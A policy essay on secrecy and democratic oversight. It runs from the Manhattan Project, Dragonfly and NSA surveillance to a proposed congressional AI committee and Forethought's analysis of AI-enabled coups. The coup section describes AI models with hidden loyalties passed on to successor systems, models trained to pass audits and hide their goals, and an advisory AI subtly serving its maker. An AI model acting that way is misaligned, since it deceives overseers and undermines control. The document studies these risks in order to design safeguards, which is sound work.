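Leo Szilard, another Chicago physicist, then wrote a petition to Truman that about 70 scientists signed. The final version, dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Szilard sent it through official channels to respect the secrecy rules. It reached Groves's deputy on 24 July, and the army issued the order to bomb Japan the next day. Groves held the petition until 1 August, then passed it to Stimson's office, which filed it. According to WGBH, an American public broadcaster,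 scientists who wanted a demonstration could not get a meeting with Truman, and he never knew of their reservations.

The petition might have changed nothing even if it had arrived sooner, because Truman would have heard divided advice. In a July poll of 150 Chicago scientists, 46 per cent favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, 26 per cent favoured a demonstration in America, and 15 per cent would have let the military use the bomb however it thought best. But compartmentalisation gave four physicists who were helping to build the bomb far more influence than the colleagues who disagreed with them, and it kept people outside the project from hearing either side.

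Edward Teller, a Los Alamos physicist, refused to support the petition because he did not think it was his place to tell the military how to use the weapon. He told Szilard that he felt entitled to pursue only one cause, "lifting the secrecy", at least about the broad issues their work raised.

The hidden spending may have created pressure to use the bomb, because officials who had avoided scrutiny had a personal reason to want a spectacular success. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior adviser, warned Roosevelt that the project would face relentless investigation if it failed. Szilard met Byrnes in May, and later recalled him asking how Congress could be expected to fund more atomic research if it saw no results for the money already spent. Szilard's memory is the only evidence for that remark, but the remark fits Byrnes's earlier warning.

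### How civilian control brought stricter secrecy

Days after Hiroshima, the government published the Smyth Report, a history of the project's science and administration. Wellerstein (2021), in *Restricted Data*, writes that the report's supporters wanted to both improve democratic debate and protect the remaining secrets. The report showed scientists what they could now discuss and, by omission, what they could not. More than 103,000 copies had sold by the end of 1946. Soviet scientists also read it closely, so even a careful disclosure informed a rival.

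The War Department wanted to keep a large role in atomic energy. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced its bill, which would have given control to a part-time commission and a powerful administrator. Military officers could have held these posts, the president would have had little power to dismiss the commissioners, and people who broke the security rules would have faced long prison sentences. May at first allowed only one day of hearings. Manhattan Project scientists, who could now speak in public, campaigned against the bill, and Truman withdrew his support.

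In December 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative bill that called for five full-time civilian commissioners. Its section on "Dissemination of Information" encouraged scientists to share basic research. In February 1946, the public learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had been seeking atomic secrets. Senators then rewrote the section and renamed it "Control of Information".

The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, transferred control of the bomb from the army to a civilian commission but made secrecy permanent. It created the category of "restricted data", now better known as "born secret" information, and allowed the death penalty for anyone who passed on such data in order to injure the United States. The commission took over in January 1947, overseen by a new congressional committee whose members could see the secrets.

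The spy scare helps to explain this combination, because some senators doubted that civilians would guard the bomb as carefully as the army would, and they wanted reassurance. Many politicians also believed that other countries could build a bomb only if American secrets leaked, although scientists told them that Soviet researchers would soon work out what they didn't already know. A government report in March 1946 recommended international control of uranium and the plants that process it, which are harder to hide than ideas. Mistrust between the United States and the Soviet Union soon ended that plan.

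Congress passed the McMahon Act without having seen the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly signed in 1943 and which promised atomic cooperation between their countries. The Act ended most of that cooperation. McMahon, who had not seen the agreement either, told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if the senators had seen it. Secrecy had stopped Congress from weighing a promise to an ally that already knew everything in the document.

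### Google's Dragonfly, 2017–2019

A company can also hide a project from the people best placed to object to it. In 2017 Google began developing a search app for China, code-named Dragonfly, that would have blocked results the Chinese government censored. Only a few hundred of Google's roughly 88,000 employees knew about it. The news site The Intercept exposed the project on 1 August 2018, using internal documents and a source inside the company.

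Within weeks, about 1,400 employees signed a letter saying they did not have the information they needed to make ethical decisions about their own work. Several resigned. The Intercept later reported that managers had shut members of the privacy and security teams out of meetings. It also reported that the project had largely stopped by December, after the privacy team discovered and challenged the project's use of data from a Chinese website. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended Dragonfly.

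The secrecy around Dragonfly mainly affected legislators, users and Google's own staff. The Chinese government, the intended customer, knew more about the project than most Google employees did, because Google's managers had discussed it with Chinese officials. Google could reasonably have wanted to keep an unfinished product from competitors, but that does not explain why its own privacy reviewers had trouble finding out about it.

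Exposure worked quickly here because staff could resign and speak to reporters without facing prison, and because the product had not yet launched. It would work less well at a national project whose staff held security clearances, or against a model that was already helping to build its successor.

### How AI differs from the bomb

Historians mostly learn about secrets that came out, so a list of famous leaks makes secrecy look less effective than it is. Britain's codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park employed around 10,000 people at its height, but the public did not learn until 1974 that it had read Germany's most secret messages, although a Soviet spy, John Cairncross, had worked there. A company that hid a project and then abandoned it might leave no public record.

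The war also made people unusually willing to keep secrets. The Manhattan Project's official history attributes its secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, more than to the threat of punishment. Dragonfly's staff had no comparable reason to stay silent. An AI project could probably appeal to patriotism if Americans believed they were racing China for survival, but a commercial developer in peacetime would find that harder.

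Cynthia Kelly, a historian quoted in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, thinks it would be impossible to hide a project of that size from Congress and the press today. Edmondson is less certain, because some intelligence work still does not appear in spending bills. Developing AI also takes far fewer people than building the bomb did. If Kokotajlo is right that a few teams could run a secret AGI effort, that effort would have fewer potential leakers than Dragonfly did.

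Theft would matter more for AI than it did for the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs described the bomb to the Soviet Union, which still needed four years to build one. A country with enough suitable chips could use stolen model weights almost at once. Failing to stop spies, as the Manhattan Project did, would be disastrous for an AI developer, which strengthens the case for guarding weights and limiting who has access to them.

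The risk of model theft does much less to justify hiding a project's existence, cost or purpose from legislators, since none of these facts would let a thief run the model. They can still help a rival. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, which Shapin considers the biggest secret of all. But AI developers already announce that they are trying to build AGI, so a rival would gain less from learning that one of them had succeeded than Stalin's scientists would have gained in 1942 from learning that the bomb would work.

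## Whether a few cleared overseers can stand in for the public

A project that keeps facts from its rivals must also keep them from most citizens. The usual compromise is to show those facts to a few cleared overseers, who are outside the project's chain of command and may not publish what they learn. In the United States, members of the congressional intelligence committees and judges on a secret surveillance court do this work. Citizens then have to rely on these overseers without seeing most of their work.

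### When a secret can be democratic

*Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno, 2017) calls transparency "the constant refrain of democratic politics" and notes that people readily treat secrecy as a sign of corruption. *Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999) argues that secrecy poses a dilemma because some policies that citizens would want work only if the details stay hidden, yet citizens cannot judge a policy they know nothing about.

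Thompson considers two partial solutions. Officials can disclose a secret later, once it has lost its value to an enemy, or they can publish a general policy and hide its particular uses. Police forces, for example, admit to using unmarked cars without saying where. But later disclosure may come after irreversible harm, and a general description may be too vague to tell citizens much.

He therefore also requires an open process in which officials justify keeping something secret. An AI developer could meet this condition by announcing that it withholds the results of biological weapons tests, and explaining why, for how long, and who can see them. People could then debate the policy without seeing the results.

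Immanuel Kant proposed an older test, under which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle could not withstand publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this test applies to the principle and not to the action, so it can leave room for actual secrets. The test is also hypothetical, which lets officials apply it privately and decide in their own favour, whereas Thompson asks for a real debate. The philosopher David Luban gives a practical reason to prefer one: officials are more likely to write policies that could withstand publicity if they expect those policies to be made public.

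*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* also addresses Thompson's argument, but starts from the authority of law. People usually have a reason to obey a valid law because it is the law, whatever it says, and the essay considers what this implies for power that a democracy uses in secret. Citizens who accept laws they dislike might also accept decisions they have not seen, provided they know that someone entitled to make those decisions did so, but a deep secret hides that too.

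The legal scholar David Pozen developed the contrast between deep and shallow secrets in "Deep Secrecy" (2010). In his account, a secret is deeper or shallower depending on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A secret is deepest when a small group of similar officials keeps it and also hides its existence. Pozen accepts that a deep secret may sometimes be justified but thinks it deserves much more suspicion than a shallow one.

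The mix of people who know a secret matters because a hundred officials in one agency may share a blind spot that a single outside judge would notice. On Pozen's scale of how deep a secret is, telling cleared overseers makes it shallower without making it public.

### Dependence, leaks and later disclosure

Rahul Sagar doubts that cleared overseers can stand in for the public. In *Secrets and Leviathan* (2013), he argues that legislators and judges get most of their facts from the executive branch, which they are meant to check. They often cannot tell what officials have left out, and they lack the expertise to dispute a claim that disclosure would do harm. Because these overseers also work in secret, citizens cannot tell a diligent committee from a lazy or complicit one.

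Sagar concludes that unauthorised disclosures remain necessary, though he finds them troubling. Nobody elects leakers or the journalists who publish their material. A leaker may have seen only some of the relevant information, or may want to win a policy dispute. He thinks disclosure is defensible if it reveals real wrongdoing on strong evidence, does no disproportionate harm and exposes no more than necessary. The leaker should also be willing to give their name so that others can judge their motives, which is a demanding condition for someone who may go to prison.

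Sagar's argument is strongest where overseers can get information only from the executive. Overseers with their own inspectors and experts would depend less on the executive, and his argument does not rule out creating an oversight body that has them.

Michael Colaresi is more hopeful. In *Democracy Declassified* (2014), he argues that leaders need secrets to compete with other countries but also need public support, which they lose if citizens suspect them of hiding incompetence or corruption. Reliably disclosing the secrets later can ease this conflict, because leaders who know that the records will come out have a reason to behave well, so citizens can more reasonably trust them in the meantime.

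To test this, Colaresi gathered data on legislators' access to national security information, the reach of freedom of information laws, and press protections in different democracies. Countries with stronger oversight tended to have more public support for defence spending and to do better in international disputes. These are correlations among a limited number of democracies, and governments that people already trust may find it easier to pass such laws.

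His mechanism also requires that voters can still punish someone later. After a war, they can do so at the next election, but a leading project might gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone opened its files.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress's strongest group of cleared overseers was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the atomic bomb. The 1946 Act that set up the civilian Atomic Energy Commission also created the committee. It had nine members from each house, with no more than five of each nine from the same party. It had its own staff and could issue subpoenas. The Act required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress placed a similar duty on the Defense Department. The committee could also send bills to both houses, a power that joint committees rarely have, so a member who disliked the commission's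 actions could try to change the law.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy looks like a much stronger check than the wartime briefing of seven congressional leaders, but it used its access largely to push for more nuclear development. Under Brien McMahon it pressed for the hydrogen bomb. It later backed nuclear submarines and civilian reactors, sometimes more eagerly than the Atomic Energy Commission did.

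Reactor safety shows how this closeness kept the public from learning about a risk. In 1957 the commission published an estimate that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. It began to update the study in 1964 and found that an accident at a larger reactor could be far worse. In 1965 it told the committee in general terms that the damage might exceed its first estimate, but did not publish the new work. That year Congress extended a law limiting the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. The public saw the working papers only in 1973, after campaigners threatened to sue.

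Sagar's point about missing facts explains little of this record, because few committees have known so much about the agency they supervised. Several leading members built careers on the success of atomic energy and came from states with large atomic sites: Clinton Anderson from New Mexico, Henry Jackson from Washington and Albert Gore Sr. from Tennessee. In 1974 Congress voted to split the commission and give safety regulation to a separate agency. In 1977 it abolished the joint committee and divided the committee's work among others.

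### From the Church Committee to notifying eight people

For many years the overseers of the intelligence agencies had the opposite weakness: they did not want to know what the agencies were doing. Small groups from the armed services and appropriations committees supervised the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), often informally. In 1956 Senator Leverett Saltonstall, a member of one of these groups, said there were matters he would rather not learn about, as a legislator and as a citizen.

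Press reports ended that arrangement. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh revealed that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, and the next month the Senate set up an inquiry under Frank Church. His committee, with six Democrats, five Republicans and about 150 staff, found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained copies of international telegrams for three decades. Legislators could have investigated earlier, but they waited until a leak made inaction embarrassing.

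The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. A 1980 law required agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", a phrase borrowed from the atomic committee. In extraordinary circumstances, however, the law lets a president report a covert action to only eight people: the two party leaders in each house, and the chair and senior opposition member of each intelligence committee.

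These eight usually attend without staff and may not discuss what they hear with colleagues. After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush's administration used similarly small briefings for an NSA programme that intercepted communications without court orders. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the intelligence committee's senior Democrat, sent Vice-President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult anyone who was, and so could not fully evaluate the programme, "much less endorse" it. He put a copy in a safe. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from *The New York Times* in December 2005.

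Judges provide another check. In 1978 Congress set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve surveillance inside the United States. The chief justice chooses its members, now 11, from serving federal judges. For most of the court's history, the judges heard only the government's side. From 1979 to 2012 the court approved more than 33,900 applications and rejected 11.

Those figures make the court look more passive than it was, because officials could amend or withdraw a weak application before a judge ruled. The court's presiding judge reported that, in one three-month period in 2013, about a quarter of applications changed substantially. But judges who improve applications one by one may still fail to ask whether a whole programme is lawful.

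### Telephone records, 2001–2015

The NSA began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk in October 2001, on the president's orders. The records showed which number had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. From May 2006 the surveillance court authorised the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an authorised investigation. The government argued that practically all call records were relevant, because analysts needed the full set to trace terrorists' contacts. Officials kept this broad interpretation of Section 215 secret, so people without access to that secret couldn't learn of it by reading the law.

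| Who | What they could learn before June 2013 | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court | The programme's rules and the government's account of how it followed them | Approve, change or refuse orders that lasted about 90 days |
| Intelligence and judiciary committees | Briefings and classified documents | Question officials and propose changes, without explaining the reason in public |
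| Other senators | A classified summary before votes in 2010 and 2011 | Vote on renewing the law |
| Other House members | The summary in 2010, but only briefings in 2011, because the House committee did not pass on the updated paper | Vote on renewing the law |
| The public | The text of Section 215 | Nothing aimed at the programme itself |

The court depended on the NSA to describe its own conduct. Analysts were supposed to search the records only for numbers they had good reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". The court had by then been renewing the programme for almost three years. Walton let the collection continue under tighter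 limits, which he later relaxed.

Some legislators objected. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned that when Americans found out how the government interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry." Secrecy rules prevented him from saying what the interpretation was.

At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added "not wittingly". Wyden had sent him the question the day before and knew the answer was wrong, but could not correct it in public. On 5 June *The Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. Clapper then apologised to the committee for a "clearly erroneous" answer.

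Officials defended the programme by arguing that NSA surveillance had helped to stop more than 50 terrorist plots, a figure that covered both the telephone records and a separate programme aimed at foreigners' communications. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could see the classified evidence, examined the claim and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Three of its five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The other two thought the programme lawful and would have kept it with changes.

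Judges also disagreed about whether the collection was legal. In December 2013 one federal judge found it probably unconstitutional, and another upheld it 11 days later. In May 2015 an appeals court in New York ruled that it went beyond what Section 215 allowed. Congress passed a law that June ending bulk collection. The law also required the government to publish significant rulings of the surveillance court, edited where necessary, and let the court hear from outside experts. In 2020 another appeals court also found that the programme had broken the law, though it let the convictions in that case stand.

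Legislators who supported the programme in secret may have guessed their voters' views correctly. In a Pew poll days after the leak, 56 per cent of Americans found the tracking of telephone records acceptable as a way to investigate terrorism. But the programme failed by Thompson's standard, because nobody had publicly defended the decision to hide such a broad reading of the law. Congress later debated that reading openly and changed the law, which undermines the claim that the debate had to stay secret.

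### How much another overseer adds

Briefing more overseers makes a leak more likely, but it also makes it more likely that someone will object to an abuse. A simple model with invented probabilities illustrates this. Suppose each of *n* overseers independently leaks the secret with probability *p*, and objects to a real abuse with probability *q*. The chance that all of them keep the secret is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Similarly, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. In the table, *p* is 1 per cent and *q* is 20 per cent.

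| Number of overseers | Chance of a leak | Chance of an objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 89.3% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 98.8% |
| 50 | 39.5% | Over 99.9% |

If each of ten overseers would miss or ignore four abuses in five, at least one of them is still very likely to object to any given abuse. Adding people beyond about 20 increases the risk of a leak considerably but adds hardly any scrutiny. On these numbers, notifying eight people instead of 20 would cut the chance of a leak from 18.2 to 7.7 per cent, but raise the chance that nobody objects from 1.2 to 16.8 per cent.

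All of this assumes that the overseers act independently. Suppose that five of the ten belong to the president's party and never object to anything he does. Only the other five might then object, and the chance of an objection falls from 89.3 to 67.2 per cent. If instead the members of each party always decide as a bloc, there are only two independent decisions, and the chance is 36 per cent. The risk of a leak stays at 9.6 per cent in both cases, because ten people still know the secret.

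A shared source of facts weakens oversight even more. Suppose all ten overseers rely on one briefing from the project, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it reveals the abuse. The chance of an objection is then 30 per cent of 89.3 per cent, or 26.8 per cent. Doubling the overseers to 20 raises it only to 29.7 per cent. Giving the original ten a second, independent and equally good source raises it to 45.5 per cent, without adding overseers who could leak.

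The surveillance court fits this pattern. By the summer of 2013, 14 judges had approved the telephone programme 34 times, but they had all heard from the same government lawyers, so their approvals were much weaker evidence than 14 separate inquiries would have been. The model also overstates what overseers can achieve, because it counts any objection as a success. Rockefeller and Wyden both objected, and neither could stop a programme by doing so. The model counts every leak as a failure, although Snowden's leak led to the reform.

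### The proposed Joint Select Committee on AI

Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, published in late 2026, calls for a committee drawn from both houses to address the danger of AI systems automating AI research. The two houses can set up such a committee by a joint vote, which the president cannot veto. The podcast host Rob Wiblin points out that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats.

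The main obstacle to a dedicated AI committee may be other legislators. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee and Senator Chris Van Hollen a joint one, but Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, says taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming Democratic chairs are lobbying against a House panel to protect their jurisdictions. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, has not taken a position.

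Congress has also created AI bodies before, with little result. DLA Piper's *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force* describes a 2024 House task force of 24 members, 12 from each party. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that such groups have failed to get bills past basic proposals and road maps.

Splitting the committee's seats evenly between the parties would help counter the party loyalty in the model, although it would let either side block a decision. Senator Ruben Gallego has asked for a Senate committee with bipartisan membership and leadership. According to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, he wants it to study safeguards, jobs, children, elections and energy, as well as how the United States can stay ahead in AI. That last task would make it resemble the atomic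 committee, which was both supervisor and promoter. A committee concerned only with automated research would have less reason to become the industry's advocate, especially if party leaders avoided appointing members whose states depend on AI companies.

Fixed terms would also make capture less likely, but would leave overseers with somewhat less expertise. The Senate limited service on its intelligence committee to eight years until 2004, when it dropped the limit after the commission on the September 2001 attacks argued that members needed longer to learn the work.

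Gallego's committee would have subpoena power, and any joint committee would need it, because the companies could otherwise choose what to reveal. It also matters who can use the power. The chair of the Senate's homeland security committee can now issue subpoenas alone, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025). This is quick, but it doesn't help the other members if the chair doesn't want to issue one.

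A recent dispute shows how a chair can shut out cleared overseers. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes a complaint by Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, that its Republican chairman had excluded the committee from interviews with Nvidia's chief executive and general counsel. Himes wanted to ask how the company's most advanced chips had reached China. A joint committee could avoid this by letting a third of its members demand documents. A 1928 law already lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee request information from a federal agency, though the courts have not settled whether they can enforce such requests.

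Enforcement could be slow here too. If a developer defied a subpoena, Congress could refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. A civil lawsuit could take years.

**Staff and technical skill.** Rockefeller's letter is the best argument for letting cleared specialists attend every briefing. Congress once employed many such specialists in its Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995. Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding that capacity in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*. The office had proved useful on secret technology in 1988, when it reported a significant risk that the software for President Reagan's planned missile shield would fail catastrophically the first time anyone needed it.

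*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a commission of public officials and private experts to bring in expertise, like those that followed the Cold War and the September 2001 attacks. A commission could recruit specialists faster than a committee. But commissions usually dissolve after they report, whereas a committee could go back to a developer after each new model.

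Staff would need some facts from outside the developers' own presentations. Wiblin suggests asking company employees questions under oath, such as which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have withheld any embarrassing safety results. Staff could check the answers about computing power against records from chip suppliers and data centres. To check whether results had been withheld, they would need access to test logs and to the people who ran the tests.

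Automated research could make independent information much harder to obtain. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2026) told senators that people would come to rely on AI-generated explanations of what their AI systems were doing. A company's managers, its auditors and a congressional committee could then all depend on the same misleading account, even if no human had lied. The committee's staff would need the underlying records and a way to analyse them without using the developer's own model.

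Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that companies have no duty to disclose most of the relevant information about automated research, and generally prefers disclosure to the public over disclosure to the government alone. Following that advice would leave the committee with fewer secrets to keep. The committee could publish a list of the kinds of information it still withheld, with its reasons and a date for reviewing each decision. That would come close to meeting Thompson's condition.

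Members would also need a lawful way to act on an objection. Senate rules already let the intelligence committee vote to disclose classified information and, if the president objects, let the full Senate decide. A joint committee could adopt a similar procedure. As long as private companies run the leading projects, most of their secrets are commercial rather than classified, so members would have more freedom to speak than Wyden had. They would lose much of that freedom if the government took over the work and classified it.

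## Whether leaders could seize power, and whether one project is riskier than several

A president who wants to cancel an election needs officials to draft the orders and soldiers to close the polling stations, and some of them may refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops a worry shared by Bostrom and Aschenbrenner that AI could do the work of the people who might refuse. The paper argues that a very small group, or even one person, could then seize control of a country, including an established democracy. It focuses mainly on heads of state, military officials and the executives of leading AI projects.

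### How coups work without AI

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain military coups. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so most will join whichever side they expect to win. The plotters therefore try to make success look certain. They capture a radio station, announce that senior generals support them and occupy important buildings. If nobody objects, the announcement starts to look true. A tenth of the army can win this way even if the rest would prefer the old government, because no unit knows what the others think and it is dangerous to ask.

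People who seize power still need others to cooperate afterwards. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where a military regime handed power back after discontent spread through society. An elected leader who removes the checks on his power one by one, as happened in Venezuela, also has to give his supporters reasons to go along with each step.

Arms manufacturers have always depended on other people in the same way. A company that builds fighter planes has no pilots of its own, and its competitors supply the same armed forces. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to seize power. A company whose AI could design and operate weapons would not need pilots, and if it was far enough ahead, it would have no serious competitors.

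### Three ways AI could replace willing accomplices

A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a country close to war hurriedly buys robot soldiers. The head of state insists that they follow his orders, since he commands the armed forces. The makers train the robots to obey both him and the law but never settle which takes priority. Davidson thinks a robot army that did whatever the president said would violate the spirit of the American Constitution, but he is not confident that the text forbids it.

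An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its institution while working for one person or group. An executive at a leading project would be best placed to create such a system. If AI systems were already building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on until it reached models used by the armed forces. Military inspectors might then be too late to find it. Researchers have trained experimental models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but in 2025 Forethought described such deception as basic and easy to discover. As AI improves, both hiding and detecting a loyalty should become easier, and nobody knows which will improve faster.

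The third danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. This might happen if one project pulled ahead of the others, or if a project's leaders kept the best systems from their own staff. An executive could demand an unrestricted model to work faster, or a president could demand one for national security. Automated research would make it easier to restrict access because, as Kokotajlo argues, few employees would still need to use the newest models.

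Each of these makes the others easier. An executive whose research systems obey only him can order them to create secret loyalties, and outsiders with weaker AI will struggle to find them. The paper illustrates this with Nathan Reeves, the fictional head of a centralised American project. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse superintelligence, so he makes later systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president moves towards war, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House. Many careful people might share his fear of the Pentagon, which makes the story more believable than one about a villain.

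### Which safeguards secrecy weakens

The paper recommends setting rules for how people may use AI, building technical barriers that enforce the rules, and giving several independent groups enough knowledge and power to intervene. Secrecy weakens some of these safeguards much more than others.

| Safeguard | Main danger it addresses | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that AI must obey the law and refuse to help with a coup | Open loyalty to a leader | Outsiders cannot object to bad rules they have not read |
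| Several commanders and several suppliers for military AI | One person controlling enough force for a coup | Small, if legislators can see who commands what |
| Audits that look for hidden objectives | Secret loyalties | Severe, if auditors cannot see the training data and the model's inner workings |
| Separate teams, joint approvals and logs of use | Tampering by insiders, including the chief executive | Small, if someone independent of the management reads the logs |
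| Disclosure of what models can do and who is using them | Exclusive access | Secrecy removes this safeguard |
| Access to powerful models for auditors and legislators | Exclusive access | Small, if the project shares models with cleared people |

Some secrecy inside a project helps. A team that trains a model should not know exactly how another team will audit it, because the training team could then prepare the model to pass. Secrecy is dangerous when it leaves everyone except one group knowing very little, while that group knows everything.

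Forethought would ideally publish all the relevant information but accepts that some of it could help thieves or hostile states. It wants the project to share even that information with a significant number of its employees, executive-branch officials, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. That would be much better than briefing only eight legislators. Employees see the work themselves, so they could notice if the project's leaders had misled the other groups.

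Contracts are another of its main safeguards. A developer could sell AI to the government on terms that forbid certain uses, and officials could not change those terms alone. But as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed, a government that dislikes one company's terms can turn to another company, so contract terms restrain it only if its other suppliers insist on them too.

A rule that AI must obey the law is hard to write because someone has to interpret the law. If the system follows the intentions of whoever wrote its instructions, that person gains too much power. If it always defers to a court or committee, that body could use it to stage a coup. If it relies on the text alone, someone may find a loophole. The paper recommends testing models and their rules on a huge number of difficult cases, including absurd ones, before anyone deploys them.

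Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, raised the opposite worry, that machines might enforce the law too well. American independence was illegal under British law, and an army of perfectly obedient robots might have prevented it. Davidson agreed that a country that automates its army will have to decide in advance which side it takes in a constitutional crisis, even if nobody notices that they are making that choice.

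### Reasons to doubt the argument

Nobody has observed an AI-enabled coup, so all the evidence for them is argument and analogy. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but the plotters relied on people, and few faced a mature democracy. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, an estimate he called "very made up". In explaining it, he supposed two uncertain steps, each with a 40 per cent chance, which gives a 16 per cent chance of both.

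The AI in the argument is also far more capable than today's. It surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and it can control robots that fully replace soldiers. By December 2026, hacking was the field in which AI had come closest to surpassing the best human experts, and armies still consisted of people. Davidson expects AI to become skilled at political strategy later than at coding, though early studies of AI's powers of persuasion surprised him. A model learning to code can run its software and see at once whether it works, but a political plan may take years to succeed or fail.

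Davidson finds it "a lot less clear" that someone with exclusive access to better AI could stage a coup without loyal systems in the government or the army. That person would probably use the AI to get such systems installed. The alternative, building a secret arsenal, would take factories as well as designs.

A company would also find it hard to gain control of physical force. Armed forces use hundreds of different systems, and the company's AI would have to make many of them controllable without contractors or military security staff noticing. Someone might also discover a secret loyalty years later by running a new test on a stored copy of the model. A president faces fewer of these problems because he can openly demand loyal machines and claim that the law entitles him to them. Davidson therefore thinks the technical hurdle is much higher for a company, although a company would have exclusive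 access to its own models by default.

Filan also argued that anyone who seizes power with AI must trust it not to have hidden goals, and that even a one in 20 chance of betrayal might deter an executive who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that companies may deploy AI widely despite similar doubts, so the same doubts might not stop a plotter. The events of 2026 give Filan some support, since a plotter could hardly depend on a model as unreliable as the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

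Efforts to prevent a seizure of power might also make one more likely. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar warns that publicising the danger could lead people who expect their rivals to seize power to try it first, and that detailed descriptions of how it might happen could give ambitious people ideas. Stronger government oversight of companies could also make a coup by officials easier. She prefers work that would be of little use to a plotter, such as audits and transparency.

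This is a good reason not to publish detailed methods, but a weak reason to avoid the subject. Ambitious leaders already know that obedient soldiers are useful, and legislators will not write rules for robot soldiers if they have never considered them.

### Power without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated even if nobody staged a coup, partly for economic reasons. Strikes have little effect when employers do not need the strikers, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to please ordinary taxpayers, as has happened in some countries that depend on oil revenue. Rich people could also become powerful faster. Amazon had to find, train and organise its roughly 1.5 million workers, but the owner of enough chips could start millions of copies of an AI model almost at once.

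Another cause would be dependence on AI for information. If events moved too fast for people to follow, journalists and judges would need AI to identify what mattered, and it might favour the company that built it. The 80,000 Hours profile gives an invented example in which a president proposes to block a merger that would give one company 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The proposal fails after a government council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would be disastrous, but the council's AI comes from one of the merging companies and subtly serves that company's interests.

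In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described how elections could continue but stop mattering. Political parties would choose candidates using biased AI from large technology companies. Few people would have jobs, so candidates would compete by promising better state payments. Voters would accept this because they were getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment.

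This scenario requires neither robot soldiers nor a conspiracy, so most of the objections to the coup argument don't apply to it. But it is harder to test, because its early stages would look like ordinary lobbying and inequality. Hadshar accepts that people might struggle to distinguish normal corruption from a permanent shift in power.

She also gives reasons why power might stay dispersed. AI may be less capable than she fears, or competition may give everyone access to good models. Most people, including most of today's elites, would lose from an extreme concentration of power and would resist it if they could see it coming. The Americans who voted against data centres in November 2026 were at least resisting a visible effect of AI.

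### One Western project or several

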